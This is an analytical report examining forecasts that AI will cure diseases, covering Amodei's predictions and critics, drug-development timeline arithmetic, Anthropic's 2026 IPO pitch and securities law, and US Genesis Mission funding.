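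Amodei rejects the view that a superintelligence would cure everything overnight. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. But a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and the best students, which would help them make more discoveries even without unusual talent.

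His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a general tool for editing genes. But experimenters first had to show that CRISPR was an immune system, which they did in 2007, and find a second RNA molecule that it needs for cutting, which they did in 2011. The editing tool followed in 2012. Better researchers might have done those experiments sooner but could not have skipped them.

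Amodei also cites AlphaFold as a "proof of principle", but immediately adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He is openly using a narrow system's success to support the case for general AI, and his argument does not depend on it. He imagines a virtual biologist that plans experiments, directs robots or people to run them and invents new methods, none of which AlphaFold does. AlphaFold does offer a small test of his claim that the rest of medicine mostly follows from a few basic advances. If he is right, one might expect it to have led to more drug tests, but Hill and Stein's data, which are imprecise, showed no such increase after three years.

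### Javorsky's objection

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) quotes Amodei's forecast and disputes its premise that a lack of intelligence is what holds medicine back. Javorsky is a doctor who has run clinical trials and whose father died of oesophageal cancer. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so she has a stake in the answer, as Amodei does. She names four main obstacles that a more intelligent machine would face.

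The first is data. Hospitals design their records mainly for billing, and by Javorsky's account up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a model that learned from the literature would also learn its mistakes. Transformer adds that there is no "Cancer Data Bank" comparable to the Protein Data Bank that AlphaFold learned from. A biopsy samples only part of a tumour at one moment, and measuring what a cell contains kills it, so researchers can't watch that cell evolve. Some companies now run many experiments to produce data for AI. A capable general-purpose model could help choose the experiments, but people or robots would still have to carry them out, and the cells would grow no faster.

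Another obstacle is that biology, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules. Javorsky writes that 97% of cures in mice fail in people, and that even the cells within one tumour differ from each other. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, because nobody had practical rules for working out protein shapes either, and the network learned from examples. Machine learning can work without such rules where there are enough measurements, but nobody has made enough for metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body. Transformer points out that problems are easiest for AI at the level of single molecules, which is usually furthest from the disease. Sickle cell anaemia, which has a single molecular cause, is an exception.

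Javorsky's third obstacle is the time that trials take. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit requires huge studies. He says regulators approve very effective treatments quickly, and gives the example of the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. Javorsky replies that COVID runs its course in about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases take decades. Both are right about their own examples, and many cancers fall between the two in duration.

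Incentives are the obstacle that intelligence seems least able to remove. In 2020 researchers reported that AI had helped them discover halicin, an antibiotic that killed dangerous bacteria in laboratory tests. Patients still cannot get it, and Javorsky blames the market, in which antibiotics rarely make money. Ten more antibiotics discovered by AI would face the same problem, unless AI also made them much cheaper to test.

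Her historical evidence is weaker than her list of obstacles. She says that the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to, by some estimates, 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals stayed largely flat. The number of publications is a poor measure of knowledge, particularly if most do not replicate. Neither outcome was flat in the United States. The American Cancer Society calculates that the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022. The Food and Drug Administration approved about 50 new drugs a year in the early 2020s, roughly twice its average in the 2000s.

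Javorsky argues that current AI systems, when specialists apply them to a clear problem with good data, already help to find drug targets, predict whether a compound will be toxic, read tumour genomes and detect cancer earlier. She would give the money to the people who build those systems, and to large studies of healthy people, better laboratory models of human disease and a shared national collection of cancer data.

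Some of what she asks for is itself research that a clever general-purpose model might speed up. She calls the search for reliable early signs that a treatment is working the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine", and Amodei wants better laboratory models for the same reason. They still disagree about whether extra intelligence or extra measurement would bring these advances sooner, and whether superintelligence is needed at all. Kapoor and colleagues make a related criticism of people who identify trials as the bottleneck but don't go on to ask how to make testing faster.

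### A calculation with round numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a medicine takes 12 years from the start of research to approval, with four years before the first human trial and eight for trials and review. If AI made the first part instantaneous, the medicine would still take eight years, a speed-up of 1.5 times.

Engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *f* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

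1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is one third. If discovery were ten times faster, the whole process would be about 1.4 times faster, and if discovery were instant, it would be 1.5 times faster. An AI that already did discovery ten times as fast as human researchers could become vastly faster and save patients less than five months.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Teslo responds to Amodei, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo objects that this confuses the chance that a drug succeeds with the time needed to find out whether it does. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI doubled that share, 100 candidates would yield 20 approved drugs instead of ten, but each would still take eight years.

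Twice as many medicines would be an enormous benefit, and in some cases patients would also get one sooner. Suppose companies test drugs for a disease one at a time, and a failure takes four years while a success takes eight. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, there will be nine failures on average before the first success, so the average wait is 9 × 4 + 8 = 44 years. With a 20% chance, there will be four failures on average and the wait falls to 24 years. The difference is smaller where companies test many drugs at once, as they do for common cancers.

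Companies may not run the trials, though, if they cost too much. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Results in rats predict the effect of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7% of their Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and can cost up to $1 billion.

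Larger effects, which Amodei emphasises, could shorten trials as well as improve the odds. For a trial that compares how often something bad happens in two equal groups, statisticians estimate the number of events they need to observe as roughly

42 / (ln *r*)<sup>2</sup>

where *r* is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. (This assumes a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance.) A drug that cuts the rate by a quarter needs about 510 events, and one that halves it needs about 90. If the patients fall ill at the same pace, the trial of the better drug can finish much sooner or enrol far fewer people.

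However, researchers must design the trial before they know how well the drug works, and they usually plan for a modest effect. They can stop early if interim results are overwhelming, as Teslo acknowledges. But Moderna's cancer vaccine nearly halved the risk of recurrence and death, and its Phase 3 trial still took three years. Assuming that the eight years of trials and review can be halved is therefore optimistic for most diseases, but not absurd.

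| Illustrative scenario | Years before trials | Years in trials and review | Total years | Speed-up | Approved drugs per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Instant discovery, doubled success rate | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Trials and review twice as fast | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 10 |
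| Instant discovery, trials and review twice as fast | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Instant discovery, trials and review twice as fast, doubled success rate | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

Halving the time for trials and review helps a patient as much as eliminating the time for discovery. One way to halve it is to measure an earlier sign of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, instead of waiting to see who survives. This works only if the early sign reliably predicts survival. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as an early sign of benefit in osteoporosis, and attributes the delay to scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

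Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years requires a tenfold speed-up, which would cut the 12 years to about 14 months. He expects very effective drugs to take roughly that long, with many in development at once. If trials and review still took eight years, drugs AI discovered at the start of a ten-year period would reach patients in the eighth year, too late for a second round that uses what researchers learned from the first. If trials and review took four years, there would be time for two rounds.

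## Do promises of cures bring in investors' money?

In November 2026, during Anthropic's initial public offering, Amodei gave investors a shorter and bolder version of his forecast. The offering raised $81.34 billion. This is the clearest case so far of a general-purpose AI company promising cures and raising a large sum, but investors were also buying into a business whose revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

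### What Anthropic told investors

Months earlier, on 11 August, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was telling potential investors that its growing work in health care and biology would improve public opinion of AI. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*, AI developers were facing tougher questions about cheaper models, public opposition to data centres and, in Anthropic's case, tension with the Trump administration. Anthropic responded to the concern about cheaper Chinese models by arguing that most users want the best model available. It presented its medical work as a way to counter public hostility, which could delay data centres or bring stricter rules.

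Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote on X that he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years". But in the same month he conceded that most people found talk of curing cancer deceptive.

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the contents are accurate, so including a promise of cures in the filing does not give it official backing.

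In a letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders write that AI will speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. As evidence, they say that drug companies already use Claude for tasks from drug discovery to clinical trials, and that it can cut the time needed to write a trial report "from months to minutes" (Constantin 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner 2026) quotes a passage on Claude's discovery of a "molecular machine" that might become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This is presumably the CRISPR-like system whose discovery the Copenhagen researcher disputes.

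These examples concern Claude itself, so the founders are not relying on the successes of narrow machine learning. The examples are weak support for the forecast because the gains they describe are so much smaller. Writing a report faster saves some months, but doctors still have to follow the patients for years first.

*AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Shrivastav's article about Amodei's claim, also covers Hassabis's use of AlphaFold as evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had recently left DeepMind for Anthropic. Investors could reasonably expect better biology from a company that employs Jumper, but hiring him does not add to Claude's record in medicine.

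### "Relics of the past"

Anthropic opened its roadshow, the pitch a company makes to investors just before it sells shares, with a video on 10 November. In it, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that the company that gets the risks right would have a "license to operate that society trusts".

This goes further than his 2024 essay, in which the five to ten years began only once somebody had built "powerful AI". An investor watching the video would start counting in 2026. The video also goes further than the founders' letter, in which AI is "potentially" curing diseases.

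Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that other doctors agreed AI could help but said long trials ruled out complete cures by then. The arithmetic supports them. If trials and review take about eight years, nearly every medicine that patients can get in 2036 has to enter human trials by 2028. If AI halved that time, the deadline would move to 2032. Keeping Amodei's promise would also take many such medicines, since cancer alone is more than 200 diseases by Transformer's count.

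A cure also has to reach people to eliminate a disease. For about a decade, pills have cured more than 95% of the people with hepatitis C who take them, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the infection in 2022.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, called forecasts of this kind "complete BS". According to Shrivastav, Leiden's reason was that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms tasked with analysing 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug. That experience is relevant, but it reflects what those firms could do when Vertex tried them, and general-purpose models have improved very quickly since. Leiden's company also sells the kind of expertise that AI companies hope to replace.

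Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said that using such a claim to sell shares reeked "of desperation". Anthropic's finances do not fit that description. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

Despite the criticism, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. The price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, reports that about $79.38 billion of the proceeds was due to Anthropic before fees. The rest went to existing shareholders.

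Shortly before the opening bell, Amodei spoke about his father, Riccardo, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure in about 95% of cases only three or four years after his death. It would be unfair to treat the speech as a sales technique, since Amodei evidently has a personal reason to want faster medical progress and investors heard the speech after the price was set.

### The case that investors bought revenue growth

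Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives the prospectus's headline figures for the first half of 2026, including a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss came mostly from accounting. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares, and as its value rose, it had to record the notes as a larger liability. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in a year.

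Most of the customers analysts discuss are not buying medicine. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note written before the public filing, identifies Claude Code, a programming tool, as the company's main advantage, with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the business coding market. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That gives investors an ordinary commercial reason to pay for scaling, because the company has to keep releasing better models to maintain its sales.

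One of the roadshow video's eleven chapters features a drug company, Bristol Myers Squibb. Two more feature the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG, and others cover products, safety research, computing power, sales to businesses and the financial model. So medicine was a visible part of the pitch, but a smaller one than the news coverage suggests.

Turner and Mowshowitz both read Anthropic's prospectus closely but came away with different impressions. Turner thinks the pitch is nothing like an ordinary company's, because Anthropic is asking investors to believe in a technology that could cure diseases, help people make biological weapons and upset the economy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells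 investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Cures would come later, as one product of the better AI.

Anthropic's use of the money supports the same conclusion. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in June that the cost of training models was driving companies like hers to go public, according to PYMNTS. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's commitments at $441 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion. The two figures must cover different contracts, but either is several times what the share sale raised. Anthropic has also started its own drug programmes, aimed at diseases that large drug companies consider unprofitable. Although these programmes are good evidence that the company intends to do something about disease, they are a poor reason to expect high profits from that work.

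The timing also favours the commercial explanation. Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, before the August reports about its health pitch. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $9 billion by January, and that the company expected it to exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Some buyers may have given Anthropic's story little weight. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most large institutions would effectively buy a share of every big AI company.

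However, growth and cures partly overlap as explanations. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were betting on sales that Anthropic had yet to make. Some may have expected much of those sales to come from medicine. The day after the listing, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) presented curing diseases as the company's plan for sustaining growth.

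Investors who bought shares mainly to finance cures have little power to make the company pursue them, because the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

### What one share sale cannot show

No one can measure how much the promise of cures affected Anthropic's share sale, because there was no identical sale without that promise for comparison. Investors heard about revenue, coding, safety and cures together.

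The effect could also be large in dollars and still impossible to detect. If the promise raised the share price by just 1%, it was worth about $800 million to Anthropic. But nobody can separate a 1% effect from the many other things that could have moved the price, which ended up 6% above the company's announced range.

People were betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets before the listing, which makes a partial test possible. Mowshowitz reports that the value implied by those markets fell by about 4% after news that the company's third-quarter revenue had grown more slowly than before. A researcher could look for a similar movement in the hours after the video appeared, though the other ten chapters appeared at the same time.

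Studies of many companies or proposals can give better evidence of cause. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained an average of 74 percentage points more than the wider market's movement would have predicted, and this extra gain did not fade in the following months.

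The gain from a new name was about as large for companies with little or no internet business as for real internet companies. This is hard to explain unless investors were paying for the label itself, rather than taking it as a sign that a company had found a better business. In *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, Cooper, Ajay Khorana and colleagues (2005) found that companies that dropped the ".com" after the crash also gained, by about 64% over 60 days, which suggests that investors rewarded whichever name was in fashion.

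These results show that an umbrella term can raise a share price, and "AI" is a similar label. They apply less well to Anthropic, which does sell AI and gave investors hundreds of pages about its accounts. Many of the companies in the study were small and followed by few analysts, and the study covered one of the most speculative markets in history. A higher share price also brings a company money only when it sells new shares, which Anthropic did but a company that changes its name doesn't have to do.

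For *The State of AI* (2019), the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in the products of about 40% of them. Start-ups classified as AI companies attracted 15% to 50% more money in each funding round than other software companies. The comparison does not show how much of this difference was due to the label and how much to the quality of the companies.

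A study of research grants offers more useful evidence about promises. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024), Hao Peng, Huilian Sophie Qiu and colleagues examined the full text of tens of thousands of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They measured the percentage of words in each application that were on a list of 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking". Applications with a higher percentage were up to twice as likely to be funded.

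The sample includes applications that failed, which avoids the common mistake of studying only the promises that worked. It still does not prove that adding "groundbreaking" to a weak proposal gets it funded. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional language were also more innovative, by their measure, and led to papers that were cited more. Researchers with better ideas may be more excited about them. The team also used a computer to replace promotional words with plainer ones and measured how the texts changed, but this did not test what real reviewers would have funded.

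Like grant reviewers, Anthropic's investors read long documents and are supposed to look past promotional language. But unlike those investors, a grant funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one proposal to give it to another. If promises of cures work the same way with investors, they may help one AI company at the expense of another without increasing total investment. The advantage to any one company must also shrink when Altman, Hassabis, Brockman and Amodei all promise cures.

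None of these studies tests the effect of promising cures. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give professional investors the same account of a company, add a passage about curing disease to half of the copies, and ask what they would pay.

### How much money goes to medicine?

Another way to examine the promise is to compare investors' and companies' spending on medical AI with their spending on AI in general.

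| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the life sciences, worldwide (Transformer) | Over $70 billion | 2020 to 2024 |
| Isomorphic Labs' latest funding (Axios) | $2.1 billion | 2026 |
| Drug discovery laboratory of Nvidia and Eli Lilly (Axios) | $1 billion | Announced total |
| Research and development by the large drug companies (The Decoder) | $150 to $200 billion | Each year |
| Anthropic's share sale (Singh) | $81.34 billion | November 2026 |
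| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to about $740 billion | 2026 |

The last figure is the sum of the spending plans that Fortune listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026): about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. At that rate, the four companies spend as much in five weeks as the world put into AI for the life sciences in five years.

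The first row covers investment by many kinds of company, while capital spending is what four companies pay for buildings, chips and other equipment, some of which serves online shopping and advertising. These different definitions can't explain a gap this large. The great majority of the money that companies spend on AI pays for general computing.

This does not show that medicine is short of money or that the promise is insincere. Narrow systems are cheap, as AlphaFold was, so biologists might have no use for another hundred billion dollars' worth of chips. If Amodei is right that general-purpose models will do the biology themselves, spending on data centres is also spending on medicine. Drug companies also spend much more on their own research than investors put into AI for the life sciences, and public research budgets add to that.

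The gap is also weak evidence about whether the promise persuades investors. The four technology companies pay for much of their construction from profits on existing products, so they may need the public's patience more than they need to persuade investors.

Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, is the obvious choice for somebody who wants to invest in AI cures, yet it raised about a fortieth of what Anthropic did. This is partly because a drug company can use only so much money at once, but the difference also suggests that most of Anthropic's investors wanted something other than cures.

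### The legal limits

American law is fairly strict about false statements of present fact. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases of "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their data when it did not, and paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, and paid $175,000. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

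An investigator can check such claims by examining the software. If Anthropic had invented its example about trial reports, the same rules would apply. A forecast that cancer will disappear within a decade is harder to challenge, because nobody can yet show that it is false.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, presumably because buyers know least about a company that has never published its accounts. Alphabet can claim the protection when it predicts cures to its shareholders, but Anthropic could not claim it for the roadshow. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can usually do so for new forecasts.

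Anthropic still has other defences. Judges had already developed the "bespeaks caution" rule, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast, and this rule does cover initial public offerings. Judges also dismiss claims based on vaguely enthusiastic statements, and Amodei's "age of miracles" probably counts as one.

In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and includes a warning that Anthropic's own technology could put humanity at risk. Length alone would not help much in court, because a warning that AI may be dangerous has little bearing on a promise to cure Alzheimer's. To address that promise directly, the prospectus would need to warn that promising drugs usually fail in trials.

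In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company may still be liable if the speaker did not really hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. Saying "I think" therefore gives some legal protection. Amodei has been making similar forecasts since 2024, so it would be difficult to show that he does not believe them. Anthropic would face a more serious problem if it had an internal study that put the cures much further off.

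The time limits on lawsuits are probably the strongest protection for companies that make these promises. Buyers must sue over a misleading prospectus or roadshow within three years of the sale, or within five years under the general rule against securities fraud. Those limits run out in 2029 and 2031, but the decade in Amodei's prediction does not end until 2036.

Jory Bell, who leads investments in AI-driven biology at the firm Playground Global, told Transformer that companies that take millions or billions of dollars on a promise to cure all disease are "potentially poisoning the well" if the cures do not appear, because investors may also lose confidence in more modest companies.

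## How have governments used these promises in budgets and regulation?

Governments hear the same promises as investors, but unlike investors they can offer public money and lighter rules. In the United States, the clearest example of public spending is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by signing an order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes America as in a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to build a platform combining supercomputers, government datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train "scientific foundation models", large models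 that learn from scientific data, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

The order lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It does not mention medicine, disease or cancer.

In December 2025 the department announced its first $320 million for the mission, largely for projects at the national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission and writes in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* that his goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

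*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26 "challenges". The institute wanted the Department of Energy to choose fewer challenges and set numerical targets for them, as the department had done for nuclear reactors, which it wants to build in half the time and run at less than half the cost.

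Medicine became prominent in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 federal agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) groups 18 challenges under five headings, the first of which is "Helping Americans Live Longer, Healthier Lives". One of the four challenges under that heading is to train models on data from hundreds of rare childhood cancers. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that patients "cannot afford to wait decades for scientific discoveries to reach them".

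By October the Department of Energy was saying that Trump had launched the mission to strengthen American leadership in "science, medicine, and technology". The programme had started with energy, security and competition with other countries. The health department had since joined it, but officials were now presenting medicine as one of its original purposes.

Part of the $5 billion had also not yet been committed. According to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal year 2027, for which Congress had not yet passed a budget. NASA's administrator estimated that the agency would contribute over $100 million over several years. The Department of Energy put just over $250 million into the research awards it announced that week.

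*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies had also committed $2.5 billion by November. Their contributions include computing power, access to models, and tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge for use. Google's share was $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. The companies set the prices of these contributions themselves, and supplying them costs less than the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the organisations that have signed agreements with the department, so federal scientists get cheap access to general-purpose models and the companies get scientists who are used to working with those models.

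### What the awards pay for

In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the problems as nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion. The largest award, about a fifth of the total, was $60 million over three years to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

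Further awards on 8 October brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The main group was 12 large projects worth $159 million. The announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), repeatedly uses "Super Intelligence" where the July announcement used "AI". The White House had unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" about a week earlier.

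Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the project descriptions suggest more ordinary tools. The table sorts nine of the 12 projects, counting a project as narrow if its description points to one kind of data or one machine.

| Project and leader | What the AI is for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion device, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Simulating and tuning one device | Narrow |
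| RNA structures, University of California San Diego | Learning from a database five times larger than today's | Narrow |
| Enzymes, University of Washington | Predicting and designing enzymes that work | Narrow |
| Underground reservoirs, University of California Irvine | Several AI agents that reason about geothermal energy | Probably general-purpose |
| Particle physics, MIT | Speeding up supercomputer calculations | Unclear |
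| Rare-earth elements, University of Illinois | Designing better extraction processes | Unclear |
| Rugged microchips, Fermilab | Designing chips for space and high radiation | Unclear |
| Particle accelerators, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Running and designing accelerators | Unclear |
| Quantum computing, Harvard University | Correcting errors | Unclear |

Five of the nine are hard to classify from descriptions of about a sentence, and several of these may use a general-purpose model to write code that runs specialised simulations. None of the nine descriptions mentions a disease. The smaller awards are also mixed. The Department of Energy's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) includes a Rice University project to predict how single mutations change a protein, a narrow use of machine learning. A list from Berkeley Lab includes "agentic AI" to help design laser-fusion experiments.

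The RNA project is the closest to AlphaFold, because it pays for the data that a specialised model would need. IFP concludes that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for the mission's goals, and that many challenges need purpose-built models. It also notes that Brookhaven, one of the department's laboratories, began the collection that became the Protein Data Bank. Genesis therefore uses the AlphaFold example quite well where it funds data and specialised models. The new "Super Intelligence" label is harder to justify. If the University of Washington designs a useful enzyme, officials will be able to present that narrow success as an achievement of "Super Intelligence", and companies building superintelligence could then cite it.

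### Was the money new?

Some physicists and other scientists suspect that Genesis takes money from their research. Congress did not create a separate budget for it. IFP reports that most of the funding came from the department's regular appropriations, although a 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, argues that the department took the $293 million it offered in March 2026 from research offices, relabelled it as Genesis money and had the same offices compete for it. Gil disputes reports that research funds are being diverted (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

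Both sides could be describing the same transactions. If an office gives up money and wins it back for an AI project, its total is unchanged, but a physicist whose experiment does not involve AI has lost a chance of funding. The first two rounds, $320 million and $293 million, together equal only about 7% of one year's budget for the department's Office of Science, and the awards last up to three years. Comparing the number of non-AI grants the office made before and after Genesis would settle much of the disagreement.

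The administration's budget requests are a better reason for scientists to worry.

| Budget | Fiscal year | Request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2026 | About $27.5 billion | About 40% lower |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | 2026 | $7.09 billion | 14% lower |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | 2027 | $7.14 billion | 13% lower |
| National Science Foundation | 2027 | $4.0 billion | 55% lower |
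| Department of Energy, new AI and quantum office | 2027 | $1.2 billion | New |

In May 2025, the White House proposed a 40% cut to the NIH, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The White House launched Genesis six months later, so it can't have been using Genesis as a substitute when it proposed the cut. Congress refused the cut. But the proposal still weakens Bhattacharya's appeal on behalf of patients who cannot wait, because he serves the administration that asked for far less money for his agency.

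The Office of Science figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* and Zhang (2026), *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. The 2027 request would have cut the office's biological and environmental research by 54%. Most of the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing would have gone to three new AI supercomputers. The department planned to take the full amount from money Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy.

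The NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy jointly fund the American arm of the Protein Data Bank. A government that wanted more systems like AlphaFold would have good reason to protect all three. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis money but worried that it came alongside a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which had funded AI research for decades.

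Congress has been harder to persuade than the agencies. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft in November offered at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis could not succeed on the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted it as its own. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators, unlike the House, also proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation. In van Lente's terms, Genesis is on the agenda, but legislators do not yet feel obliged to pay for it.

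### What Burgum and Wright said about cancer

Two cabinet members with no responsibility for health have promised that AI will bring progress against cancer. Demsas collects their remarks from The Hill, Gizmodo and Fortune. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum listed curing cancer among the "wonderful things that can come from AI" and said that AI was "not only gonna cure cancer" but would eliminate drudgery and repetitive jobs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said AI could help make most cancers, including many that are now fatal, "manageable conditions".

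Their departments control resources that AI companies need. Interior manages vast areas of federal land, and in July 2025 Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres. Both men were speaking as supporters of the industry while many towns were resisting data centres. In the remarks Demsas quotes, neither man specifies which kind of AI would do the work, so listeners have only the shared name "AI" to connect a cancer treatment with a data centre.

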